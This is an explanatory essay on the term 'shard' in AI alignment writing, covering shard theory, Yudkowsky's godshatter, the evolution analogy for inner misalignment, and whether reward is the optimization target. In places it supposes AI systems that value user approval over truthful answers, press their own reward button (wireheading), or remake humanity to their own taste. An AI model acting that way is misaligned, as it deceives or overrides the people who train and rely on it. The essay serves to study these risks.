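# Shards of Values and Shards of Rationality: What the Word Means and Why a Part Is Not the Whole

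## What "shard" means and what it is a part of

In writing on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, a shard is a piece of a larger structure of values or reasoning. The word spread after 2022, when the researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory, an account of how reward builds values piece by piece. Rationalists, an online community interested in sound reasoning that produced much early alignment work, had already used the word for human desires. People now also use it loosely for any small preference in a mind, or for a fragment of kindness or good judgement.

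The claim that an AI has a shard of human kindness means only that something in the system, in at least some situations, pushes its decisions towards the good of others, much as kindness does in people. It leaves open how often the push occurs, how strong it is beside the system's other tendencies, who counts as "others", and what their good consists in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on alignment, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute show how widely the answers can differ in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on If Anyone Builds It, a companion site to their book. A powerful AI that cared a little about people might hold them forever to the moral views of the 2020s. Or it might count all forms of life nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations,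 not forecasts, but both would fit the description "it cares a little".

The evidence for such a claim is usually behaviour, which can have more than one cause. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not thereby 95 per cent nice, because many different internal arrangements could produce the same record. Soares makes a parallel point about evolution in *Niceness is unnatural*, arguing that many traits other than kindness could have served the same function for our ancestors. A chatbot that comforts a grieving user may have a lasting tendency to favour the user's good. It may equally have a tendency to produce whatever earns approval, or to continue a conversation as a considerate person would. In an ordinary conversation, the three could look the same.

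### Four relations between a piece and its whole

People use the word "shard" for at least four relations: remnant, component, approximation and partial match. This division is not established, and none of the writers discussed here draws it, though "approximation" is already a common word for the relation it names here. The division serves only to distinguish cases that are all called "shards".

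A shard is one of many pieces in place of what might have been a single goal. Yudkowsky describes human desires this way in *Thou Art Godshatter*, on the site Read the Sequences. Natural selection favours genes by one criterion, roughly how many copies of themselves they leave, yet people want sugar, status, music and the company of their children. "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire", he writes, and he calls the result godshatter.

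A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Suppose a chooser has the utility function U and is considering an action a. The chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome o by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum is the action's expected utility, and the chooser takes the action with the largest sum. No utility function can describe someone who prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the car and the car to the train, because it would have to satisfy U(train) > U(bus) > U(car) > U(train), which is impossible. Such a person might also pay a small fee for each exchange of tickets and end up with the original ticket and less money. Choices are coherent when one utility function describes them all, and beliefs are coherent when one assignment of probabilities describes them all.

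Yudkowsky's metaphor "splintered" can mislead, because no human ancestor ever held the whole goal and then lost most of it. Natural selection is not a mind with a utility function, and, as Yudkowsky himself points out, nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Desires developed inside organisms that were selected by a single external criterion.

Shard theory concerns components and draws on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system acts and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely. The system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Pope and Turner think that something similar happens in the brain. Their best-known example is a child's liking for juice. CHAI's *The Shard Theory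 of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, uses friendship instead. When a friend smiles, the person's reward centre becomes active. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or the idea of telling a joke. When the friend is next nearby, those thoughts come more readily and incline the person to spend time with the friend again. The summary calls this influence a "friendship-shard".

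The friendship-shard is one of the many learned influences that together make up how a person decides, not a piece broken off from something. The whole is the full set of these influences. *Is strong coherence anti-natural?* contrasts this picture with strong coherence, in which a system's decisions come close to maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function. The essay argues that humans and other animals have influences that vary with context instead of strong coherence. If so, the whole that a shard belongs to need not be a single goal.

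An approximation is a method that follows an ideal part of the way. For beliefs the usual ideal is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence E should change one's confidence in a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 9 per cent of healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 90 are ill and test positive, while 891 are healthy and test positive, so a positive result means about a 9 per cent chance of illness. A doctor who has never done this calculation, but who orders a second test whenever the disease is rare, has part of what Bayes' rule provides. She is rightly less confident in a positive result when the disease is rare, but she could not say how much less confident to be.

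Yudkowsky holds that all successful thinking relates to the ideal in this way. In *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, also on Read the Sequences, he argues that any part of a thought process that helps to find the truth must agree with Bayes' rule at some point, however noisily. He calls whatever does so Bayes-structure. Another essay on the same site adds that an approximation succeeds or fails according to how close it comes to the ideal calculation.

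The phrase "comes close" is less clear than it sounds. Many cognitive scientists hold that the mind approximates Bayesian inference. In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) asks what it means for a mind to approximate one computation by carrying out another. He examines three readings and finds problems with each. The question matters for the doctor's habit because her decisions may agree with Bayes' rule in most of the cases she meets, even though the process behind them contains no probabilities.

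Two separate minds match partially when one shares some of the other's values. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that ends up with drives a little like curiosity and the wish to conserve nature. An observer could fairly call it partly aligned. But even conservation-minded people might edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature if they could, and this AI might preserve humanity only after editing it to its own taste. A match can hold in the situations someone has examined and fail in others. This matters for today's language models because developers fine-tune them, training them further on a narrower set of examples to change how they behave. Fine-tuning on polite and helpful answers should produce a system that resembles a kind person in conversations like those in the examples, but the resemblance may not extend to other situations.

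The same piece can be a shard in several of these senses. A taste for sugar is a remnant of genetic fitness and a component of the values of the person who has it. If an AI has some kindness, that kindness is a component of the AI's own values and makes those values a partial match to human ones. The kindness could be complete as a component but badly incomplete as a match. So readers learn little from the claim that something is "only a shard" unless the speaker names the whole.

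### Where the word has a definition

Among these uses, only shard theory defines "shard". For Pope and Turner, a shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts and was formed by reinforcement events. In a reinforcement event, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Because the definition includes a shard's origin, an inborn reflex would not qualify, however much it influenced behaviour. A researcher who says in this sense that an AI has a shard of kindness is therefore making a claim about the system's training history, and others can look for evidence against it.

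Elsewhere the word is a figure of speech. "Shard of rationality" appears to have no founding text. It extends the usage from values to reasoning, and the essays closest to the idea, such as *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, don't use the word. The phrase is useful for describing a sound habit of inference in a mind that lacks others, as long as nobody assumes that the mechanism of shard theory also applies.

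Software engineers use "shard" in an unrelated sense, for one of the pieces they get when they split a large file, such as a trained model, for storage. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, joked about the coincidence in *Shard theory confirmed*, where he announced that he had downloaded the language model gpt-neox-20b, found that it had exactly forty-six shards, and concluded that his theory was correct. As the word suggests, the engineers' whole file existed first, and anyone who has all the pieces can put it back together. This is mostly not true of values and habits of reasoning.

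### Having a part and having the whole

To say that a system has a part of something is to make an existence claim. Write v for a value such as kindness. The claim is that there is at least one context in which v really does move the system's decisions:

∃c : v is active in c

To say that the system has the whole is to make a completeness claim. Write W for the whole, which might be all of human values. The claim now runs over every part of W and over every context in which that part ought to count:

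∀v ∈ W, ∀c : v is active in c as it should be

A single genuine instance proves the existence claim, and a single gap refutes the completeness claim. The opposite conclusions are harder to prove. No number of unkind acts strictly proves that a system has no kindness, since it may be kind in a context nobody has tried, and no number of kind acts proves that its kindness has no gaps. People readily judge one another this way. A man who returns a lost wallet has shown some honesty. If he later cheats on his taxes, he has shown that his honesty is incomplete, but he was still honest when he returned the wallet.

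Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, is an extreme example. It consists only of a huge table of inputs and responses. *Against strong bayesianism* describes a version whose table lists the best action, according to some utility function, for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. The machine acts exactly as an ideal agent would for a million years, and then its table runs out. Every test within that time would support the completeness claim, even though the claim is false. Real systems are not lookup tables, and success over a wide range is usually decent evidence of success somewhat beyond it. But that inference depends on knowing how the system works inside, as well as how it scored.

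A missing part makes a claim of completeness false, but it may still be harmless. A person with no ear for music lacks one of the things that people value, but isn't dangerous for that reason. How much a missing part matters depends on what it is, how much power the system has, and whether anything else makes up for the loss. These are questions of fact, not logic, and most of the dispute about shards of value is about them.

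Part of that dispute also comes from an ambiguity in "a little". Suppose, as a simplification, that human values are a weighted sum of n separate concerns, H = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ. An AI might have some of the terms and lack the rest. Or it might have all of H, but with a tiny weight ε beside some other goal A:

U = (1 − ε)A + εH

In both cases one could say that the AI has a little of human values, but the effects differ greatly. If the AI has all of H at a low weight, people can do quite well once A is saturated, meaning that further resources no longer add to it, because H then decides what happens to the remainder. If A never saturates, H may receive nothing. If terms of H are missing, extra resources do not bring them back. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against mistaking missing terms for a low weight. The mistake is easy to make because a low weight looks like a modest assumption, but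 the formula contains all of H, so anyone who relies on it is claiming that no part of H is missing. Treating the AI's preferences as a simple sum is also a generous assumption. On If Anyone Builds It, they add that an AI's preferences would not be independent of one another, so its larger concerns would probably distort a small concern for people.

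## How one evolutionary goal became many human desires

Yudkowsky took the word "godshatter" from Vernor Vinge's 1992 science fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Its galaxy contains godlike intelligences called Powers. One of them, Old One, revives a long-dead spaceman named Pham Nuwen to act as its agent. When an enemy called the Blight kills Old One, the dying Power forces a vast amount of information into Pham's mind. According to SuperSummary's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, his companion Ravna recognises this as godshatter, her people's term for the information a dying Power downloads into someone. Clute (2020), in an introduction to the novel, calls Pham a "partial" of the Power inside a human psyche.

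Pham does not understand the godshatter he carries. He loses awareness for hours while it works, and he can't explain some of the notes he has left on the ship's display. But the godshatter still serves Old One's purpose. It leads him to a distant planet and a weapon that can stop the Blight, and he dies using it.

Yudkowsky kept Vinge's idea of a lesser mind that carries pieces of something it cannot comprehend, but changed much of the rest. A mind made Vinge's fragments deliberately, and they still serve its plan. Human desires came from natural selection, which has no plan, and many of them no longer serve reproduction. Vinge also keeps Pham distinct from the godshatter he carries. In a passage near the end, reproduced on the website Zhurnaly, the two are still named separately as they face the same destruction. Yudkowsky's title, *Thou Art Godshatter*, instead equates the reader with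 the godshatter, because the fragments are the reader's own desires.

### From fitness to a taste for sugar

The question in the November 2007 essay is why people don't simply want to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness. This is a measure of how successfully someone passes on genes, both by having children and by helping relatives, with each relative weighted by kinship. A full sister counts for one half, because she has a 50 per cent chance of sharing any given genetic variation. A gene that led someone to give up one child so that a sister could raise three more would tend to spread, since 3 × ½ = 1.5, which is more than 1. Our ancestors helped their sisters because they loved them, without doing this calculation.

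Yudkowsky argues on Read the Sequences that a creature that wanted only fitness is possible in principle. It would not need hunger, because it would eat knowing that starving creatures leave no descendants. It would not need curiosity, as long as it knew that apparently pointless investigation often proves useful. And it would give up sweets as soon as they became harmful. But it would need to know a great deal. Biologists worked out many causes of reproductive success, such as the exchange of favours between unrelated animals, only in the last century, and an animal that tried to maximise its fitness without that knowledge would do badly.

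Early brains had no concept of fitness, but they could learn from rewards, and mutations could change what an animal found rewarding. An animal can't foresee that fruit eaten in autumn will become fat that carries it through the winter and lets it have young the next summer, but it can notice at once that an apple tastes good. Animals that enjoyed sweet food left more offspring on average, so the genes for that enjoyment spread. Yudkowsky gives the same explanation for the pleasures of sex, strong alliances and discovering important truths. Each came soon enough after the behaviour for an animal to learn from it, and each correlated with reproduction over the long run.

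Much later, our ancestors began to plan by reasoning about distant consequences, and they used this ability to get more of what they already enjoyed. Attaching planning to the existing rewards was a far smaller change than replacing them all with the single goal of fitness. A human engineer might have made the larger change, but natural selection cannot redesign a brain in that way.

Then people changed their surroundings. Write S for how well an action satisfies a taste, and F for what the action does to fitness. The taste spread because, in the ancestral environment, satisfying it tended to help:

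E(F | high S, ancestral) > E(F | low S, ancestral)

The inequality does not cover a world with sweet shops and contraception, where an action can fully satisfy a taste and do nothing for fitness, or harm it. Human brains do not check whether the old relation still holds, so people still want sugar and sex as their ancestors did, even though the usual results of getting them have changed.

### Why a desire does not lead back to its source

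A shard in this sense is a desire that evolved because it increased fitness but that contains no reference to fitness. A woman who examined her own liking for sugar would find sweetness, pleasure and perhaps memories of childhood, but nothing about descendants. She also couldn't work out from the liking what evolution had selected for, because selection for surviving the winter alone could have produced the same liking. Biologists narrow down such possibilities by comparing species and studying genes.

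Reasoning in the other direction, from the evolutionary goal to the desires, looks more promising. *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* argues that human values are complex but have a well-understood origin, so researchers can predict them from evolutionary theory and test the predictions by ordinary psychological methods. This would help anyone trying to describe human values to an AI. But fitness alone predicts very little, since selection for fitness also shaped spiders and ducks. To predict a taste for sugar, a researcher also has to know about fruit, winters and primate digestion.

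Learning about inclusive fitness doesn't make people want it, either. Yudkowsky imagines people responding to the idea of pursuing fitness all day with "Where's the fun in that?" A biologist can understand inclusive fitness perfectly and still use contraception without feeling any contradiction.

### What the analogy predicts for AI

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They do this to lower its loss, a score for how badly it is doing. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Yudkowsky argues that training on even a very exact and simple loss does not give the system the aim of lowering that loss. His evidence is that natural selection did not give humans the aim of maximising fitness. Alignment researchers call such a mismatch inner misalignment.

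Training could leave a system valuing a fragment of its objective or a correlate of it. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for answers that are both true and clear. If it ends up valuing only clarity, it has a fragment, because clarity was part of what they rewarded. If it ends up valuing the user's approval, it has a correlate, something that usually accompanied good answers in training but was never part of the objective. Most human desires are correlates of fitness. Eating sweet food, for example, is not part of reproducing, though loving one's children comes closer. Developers could complete a set of fragments by adding the missing ones, but adding more correlates may never produce the full objective.

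A single case shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not that it usually will. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate from June 2024, a character named Simplicia objects that engineers successfully train networks for very specific tasks all the time. They do, but human ancestors were also good at reproducing in the environment that shaped them. The evolutionary argument is about what a system will pursue when its circumstances change, and success at the trained task doesn't settle that question.

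### Pope's objection

Pope thinks that people have drawn on the wrong stage of human history. Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, points out that natural selection never acted on anyone's values directly. It acted on genes, and genes influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. A person's values then form during life, a process that shard theorists prefer to any account in which genes write desires into the brain. Let V be someone's values, L the learning process, R the reward circuitry and E the surroundings the person grows up in. Once we know L, R and E, the evolutionary history G tells us nothing more about V:

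P(V | L, R, E, G) = P(V | L, R, E)

Training an AI resembles the step from L, R and E to V. It adjusts the network's own parameters, much as experience adjusts a brain, whereas selection could only change the genome, which has far fewer parameters than a network or a brain. A developer who wants to know how a training signal shapes values should therefore study how individual people come to value things. There are billions of people, with varied rewards and upbringings, and researchers can observe them and even run experiments. The evolution of the human species is harder to study because it happened only once, under largely uncertain conditions.

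Pope also argues that selection could not have produced people who cared about fitness itself. Selection needs variation, and ancestral humans could not differ in how much they valued fitness because none of them had the concept. In a remark Pope quotes, Turner makes the related point that if reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about fitness cannot come to value it. Children learn early to think about people and lollipops, so they can easily come to value both.

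In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope assigns rough weights to different sources of evidence about how a training objective relates to the values it produces. Pope gives human learning about 60 per cent and human evolution about 4 per cent, and divides the rest among sources such as economics, game theory and results from machine learning. Pope describes these numbers as not very deeply considered, and in a later note shifts a good deal of weight towards machine learning.

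Pope and Yudkowsky agree that a trained mind need not adopt the objective behind its training. Most people would not press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a beloved relative, and Pope counts this as misalignment between people and the signal that trained them. But Pope also expects that a person who grew up loving dogs, and then gained enormous power, would not wipe dogs out. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about how far a trained mind's values will stray from the things that training rewarded.

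### Replies to Pope

The best reply comes from Wei Dai, in the comments under Pope's essay. It starts from a defence of Pope's position by another commenter, Nora Belrose, who suggests that the target of human learning is roughly to want the things that contributed to fitness in the ancestral environment. By that standard, people are quite well aligned. Dai asks why the target was this set of imperfect stand-ins rather than fitness itself or something closer to it. He answers that anything closer was probably too hard. Over millions or billions of lives, selection arrived at rewards that were easy enough to learn from and good enough for reproduction, and a failure in any one life carried little risk of global catastrophe.

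Belrose is more hopeful, and thinks the same evolutionary record suggests that alignment should be easy. She argues that people reliably learn to care about food, love and revenge because they get frequent feedback about them within their own lifetimes. Dai replies that some people care about things that give no such feedback, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does about the vast number of lives the future might hold. Belrose attributes such concerns to thousands of years of culture, and suggests that developers could pass them on by training AIs to imitate the human thinking that leads to them.

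Dai makes a strong reply by accepting Pope's account of learning and asking where R came from. Evolution shaped human reward circuitry over an immense number of trials, while developers have to choose an AI's rewards themselves, in far fewer attempts. They also want particular results and can't simply swap them for whatever is easiest to teach. But the reply doesn't support the stronger claim that a trained system's goals will bear little relation to its objective. On this view, the outcome depends on how well developers choose the rewards, and we can learn little about that from human evolution.

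Turner's point about concepts also gives optimists some support. A language model can learn about human welfare from text before anyone rewards it for being helpful, so developers may be able to reinforce its thoughts about welfare. Evolution couldn't reinforce thoughts about fitness in our ancestors because they had no concept of it. Still, the biologist who understands fitness and uses contraceptives anyway shows that a mind can have a concept without valuing what it refers to.

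Other critics deny that human evolution was a failure of alignment. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence greatly increased our success by evolution's measure, when it might have led to extinction. This fairly describes the record so far, but it could be true even if nobody wants fitness, in which case the success will last only while people's other desires happen to produce it. In the discussion of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a commenter concedes that it is sloppy to call fitness evolution's objective, but still finds natural selection a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment. The concession does little to weaken Yudkowsky's account of sugar, which requires only that some genes spread more than others.

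The dispute is also about speed. Contraception and sweet shops appeared far too quickly for selection to adjust human tastes, and some researchers fear a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which a system's abilities suddenly improve and its alignment fails to keep up. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sudden growth in human abilities had a cause specific to evolution. Other animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, but culture let humans pass some of it on. AI training has no comparable loss to overcome, so on this view the human case is no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* observes that Pope claims only that the history doesn't support anybody's forecast, including an optimistic one.

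### Whether the original goal has any authority

Yudkowsky thinks the splintering was good: "And this is well, I think, though I'm a human who says so." The alternative he describes is a future in which people's descendants fill the galaxies with maximally efficient replicators. He mentions *The Mote in God's Eye*, a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle about a species whose members gradually evolve to be obsessed with outbreeding one another, and he is thankful that this has not happened on Earth. He later argued that losing even one component of human values could ruin a future steered by the rest, but he doesn't regret the loss of fitness as a goal.

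His reason is that people judge the matter by the desires they have. They like novelty, elegance and challenge, so a universe of replicators looks dreary to them. He admits that these tastes came from natural selection, but answers "So what?" The cause of a desire is not automatically the standard for judging it. A couple may have a son because they need help on the farm, but this doesn't settle what the son should do with his life.

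The origin of human desires might still count against them. Philosophers who make evolutionary debunking arguments hold that if selection shaped our moral beliefs for reproduction and not for truth, we have less reason to trust them. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, and point out that some humans are sadists. Yudkowsky's "So what?" is a good answer to someone who says we ought to serve fitness, but a weaker one to someone who asks whether our present desires are good, because he relies on those same desires when he approves of them.

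An AI could likewise approve of how its own values had splintered. If training made it value something correlated with helpfulness, it might learn exactly what its developers had intended and care as little about it as people care about evolutionary fitness. This would matter to the developers in a way that contraception cannot matter to natural selection, because the developers wanted a particular result and natural selection doesn't want anything.

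## How reinforcement forms a shard of value

Pope and Turner posted their essay *The shard theory of human values* on the AI Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, in September 2022. They argue that genes provide only a fairly crude reward system, and that a person's values grow out of what that system happens to reward. They offer the details as speculation, but those details are specific enough to follow step by step.

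### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner start from theories that, as CHAI notes, have a basis in neuroscience. They assume that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out mostly random. Genes may determine its overall layout, but experience sets most of the fine connections between neurons. Genes can therefore build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, because the taste buds are always in the same place, but they can't easily build one that responds to the thought of death, because every child has to learn what death is, and the concept may end up in different neurons each time. Pope and Turner compare the problem to searching a trained neural network for whatever represents "tree". They conclude that evolution could not attach fear directly to the idea of death, and that it could not build in many other values for the same reason.

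They also assume that the brain learns by prediction. A baby who drops a spoon comes to expect a clatter, and when the spoon lands silently on a rug her expectations change. This is self-supervised learning, in which the learner checks its predictions against what happens next and needs no teacher. Language models learn from text in much the same way, by predicting the next word. Over time the baby builds a world model, an internal picture of her surroundings that includes things she can't currently see.

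Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. Inborn circuits deep in the brain produce reward under certain conditions, such as when a hungry baby tastes something sweet. The reward makes whatever the baby was thinking and doing just beforehand more likely in similar situations. She forms beliefs about where the juice is through prediction, and reward makes her tend to go and get it.

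### From a reflex to a plan

Suppose a hungry baby waves her arm, happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and sucks on it. The sugar triggers reward, which makes her a little more likely to grab a pouch the next time one is in front of her. After enough repetitions, she reaches by reflex when a pouch is in the middle of her view. The reflex doesn't help her get juice that is behind her, because she can't see the pouch that would trigger it.

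Once the baby has a simple world model, she can represent the juice as being behind her. One day she happens to turn round while thinking this, sees the pouch, and grabs it as usual. This time the reward strengthens turning round as well as grabbing. It strengthens turning round specifically when she thinks there is juice behind her, so she doesn't learn to do it all the time.

Later she learns to predict what her movements will do. She can then start crawling round the sofa because she expects to see a pouch, and reward strengthens this simple planning just as it strengthened the reflex. Eventually she can ask for juice, look in the fridge, or remember that her grandmother keeps some. She learned everything that concerns juice, starting from the response to sugar that her genes gave her.

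A small calculation illustrates how reward could have this effect. It uses a policy gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. The calculation does not come from Pope and Turner, and a baby's brain surely works differently in detail.

The baby is in her high chair with a pouch in front of her, and she can either grab it or not. Let g be the strength of her preference for grabbing and n the strength of her preference for not grabbing. The chance that she grabs is

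p = e^g / (e^g + e^n)

Both preferences start at 0, so p is 0.50. When she grabs and receives a reward R, the method changes both preferences:

g ← g + R(1 − p)

n ← n − R(1 − p)

The reward is 1. The step size, which scales every change, is also 1, so it has no effect here. Many algorithms subtract an average level of reward, called a baseline, before making the change, but this calculation does not. The first rewarded grab moves g to 0.50 and n to −0.50. The second moves them less, because grabbing was already likely.

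| Rewarded grabs in the high chair | g | n | Chance of grabbing in the high chair | Chance of grabbing in the bath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The chance of grabbing in the bath stays at 0.50 because the example gives the bath its own pair of preferences, which nothing has changed. Real brains and networks rarely keep two situations so separate. If half of the gap between g and n carried over from the high chair, the chance would rise to 0.68. How far a shard extends therefore depends on which situations the learner represents as alike, as well as on what earned the reward, so even the baby's complete history of juice is not enough to predict what she would do in the bath.

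The calculation also shows why Turner had to correct his early claim that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he added a note to his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* saying that this is not true of policy gradient methods in general. In the example, reward changes n, the preference for not grabbing, even though n did nothing to bring about the grab. Turner now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This claim is weaker, and it means the usual definition of a reinforcement event is only approximately right.

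### What Pope and Turner mean by their terms

Pope and Turner use "value" for any context-dependent influence on decisions, which is much broader than ordinary usage. In this sense, a man trying to give up smoking still has a value that pulls him towards cigarettes after dinner, even if he wishes he didn't have it. Someone could likewise have a shard of kindness that they would not endorse.

The full definition of a shard adds that the reinforcement events behind it were similar to one another. The juice-shard is everything that steers the child towards juice because juice once led to sugar and sugar to reward. A subshard is one component of a shard. The juice-shard's subshards include grabbing a visible pouch and turning round when the juice is behind her.

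Pope and Turner use "context" to mean the signals that reach a circuit from the rest of the brain, not the person's physical surroundings. Two children at the same table can be in different contexts if one is thinking about her drink and the other about the dog. A child who remembers there is juice in the fridge can be in a juice context with no juice in sight. This makes the definition more plausible, since people act on things they can't see, but it makes contexts harder for an outsider to identify.

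It is tempting to imagine the juice-shard as a small creature in the child's head that wants juice. Pope and Turner say that shards are not full subagents, with world models and mental workspaces of their own. The child has one world model, and all her shards draw on it. Most shards, they estimate, are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, but it doesn't plan for the winter. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Shard Theory* goes further, and suggests that a large network could contain shards intelligent enough to play negotiation games with one another. Both descriptions could be right about different shards. But a shard that can negotiate is at least close to being a subagent, and the definition has no line that would separate the two. (Pope and Turner describe the way shards jointly settle on a plan as a kind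 of bidding.)

The baby begins with a few reward circuits and a mostly random cortex. The reflex comes first, then the juice-shard, and her values as a whole are the shards that have accumulated so far. The juice-shard, like the friendship-shard, did not break off from a complete set of values or from a general desire for good things that later split into juice, toys and friends. If she grows up with no interest in music, she has not lost a piece that she once had.

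### Why the juice-shard steers towards juice and not towards reward

*Reward is not the optimization target*, which Turner published in July 2022, argues that agents trained with reward usually don't end up seeking reward itself. On this view, although reward built the child's juice-shard, the child probably doesn't treat juice as a way of getting reward. Textbooks suggest otherwise when they define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, someone who goes out for pizza with friends would be a reward optimiser if she would happily skip both the pizza and the friends, as long as her reward circuits became active.

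Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts a person is having when it arrives, making them more likely next time. The woman eating pizza was thinking that it would be fun to see her friends, that the pizza shop was near and that the slice was in her hand. Reward strengthens thoughts like these and does not create new ones about reward. If she had been thinking "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry", reward would have strengthened that thought and moved her a little closer to caring about reward itself. Most people don't think this way while eating, and babies certainly don't.

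The formula for the baby's choice contains g and n but not R, which appears only in the rule that changes g and n. So if an empty pouch looks full, she will still grab it with probability 0.82.

Turner also considers a robot that a person rewards, by pressing a button, each time it puts trash in a bin. If the robot became clever enough to understand the button, it could press the button itself, but it would foresee that doing so would train it to press buttons and put away less trash. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't try to stimulate their own reward centres directly, which alignment researchers call wireheading. A man who loves his dogs, for example, can foresee that he would neglect them if he did this.

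This works only if the robot already cares about trash when it discovers the button. If it hits the button by accident early in training, reward will strengthen button-pressing as it would any other behavior. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine out of the crib. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, an appraisal of the theory from psychology and neuroscience, describes a famous accident that fits his warning, in which a researcher named Milner misplaced an electrode in a rat's brain. Rats that could switch on an electrode in that area by pressing a lever did so until they were exhausted, and ignored food even when they were starving. They may have had no idea of reward, but they pressed the lever more because pressing it produced a great deal of reward.

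Some human behaviour is harder for Turner to explain. He concedes that if people had to choose between pizza without pleasure and pleasure without pizza, most would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. Pleasure and reward may not be the same in the brain, and Turner says he doesn't know how they are related. He expects people and AI systems to value reward somewhat, but less than the other things they value.

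The argument does not apply to some kinds of reinforcement learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward to be the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs of how broad that range is. Some proofs exist for simple cases. In value iteration, an algorithm works backwards from every reward in the environment and assigns each earlier state a value according to what it can lead to. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would spread back to the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get it. Turner replies that this requires the agent to take account of every state and action. A real agent that tried everything once would soon die. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, in which the agent does not plan with a learned model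 of what its actions will lead to. People do plan that way, at least for important decisions, so the essay applies less directly to them than the pizza example suggests.

Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the algorithm from what it produces, as one commenter on the essay suggests. A policy gradient algorithm adjusts the baby's preferences in the direction of more reward, but the baby isn't necessarily trying to get reward when she acts on those preferences.

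But the range of training matters too. An agent that has only earned reward for putting away trash can do well by caring about trash. If an agent has earned reward for solving mazes, writing sonnets and fixing code, caring about mazes helps with only one of the three, while caring about reward would help with all of them. Turner acknowledges this but answers that the training selects just as strongly for agents that care about doing each of the tasks. That is true, but as the number of tasks grows, such an agent needs more and more separate concerns, and a single concern for reward starts to look simpler. This is a serious weakness in the argument as it applies to modern language models, because they are trained on a very wide range of tasks.

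### What the theory is meant to explain

Most people would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but many would not send the price of the shoes to save a child on another continent. This is odd on the usual account of rational choice, because the benefit is the same. Pope and Turner explain the difference by the contexts in which people learned to help. As children they comforted a crying friend or picked up someone's dropped toy, and received a smile or praise. The person in need was almost always in the room. A shard formed in those situations would be active at the pond and much less active in front of a charity's website, just as the baby's grabbing grew stronger in the high chair but not in the bath.

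They explain some inconsistent choices about money in a similar way. Many people would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but if both dates were years away, they would gladly wait the extra day. Someone who simply discounts the future at a steady rate can't do this. If each day of delay multiplies the value of money by a factor d, she takes the $500 when

500 > 505 × d

which means that d is below about 0.99. Moving both payments back by t days multiplies each side by d^t and leaves the comparison unchanged. Pope and Turner suggest that money within reach activates different shards from money in the distant future. They admit that they lack a satisfying account of why it should.

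They also concede that a result with pigeons is awkward for their theory. Pigeons will take a small amount of food now over a larger amount a few seconds later, but prefer the larger amount when both are further off. Pigeons have never had wages or savings, so the same reversal in humans may depend less on a person's history with money than the theory suggests. Pigeons do learn by reinforcement, and some common feature of reward learning may cause the reversal in both species. But the learning process itself would then explain the reversal, without any need for shards.

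Experiments on attention give better evidence that reward can create context-dependent influences. *Shard theory is it true for humans* describes a 2016 study by Anderson and colleagues in which people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The rewarded colours later caught their attention immediately, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain's reward system. This is close to what shard theory predicts, on a small scale. Psychologists would have predicted the same from a century of work on conditioning, so the result supports the parts of the theory that were already well established.

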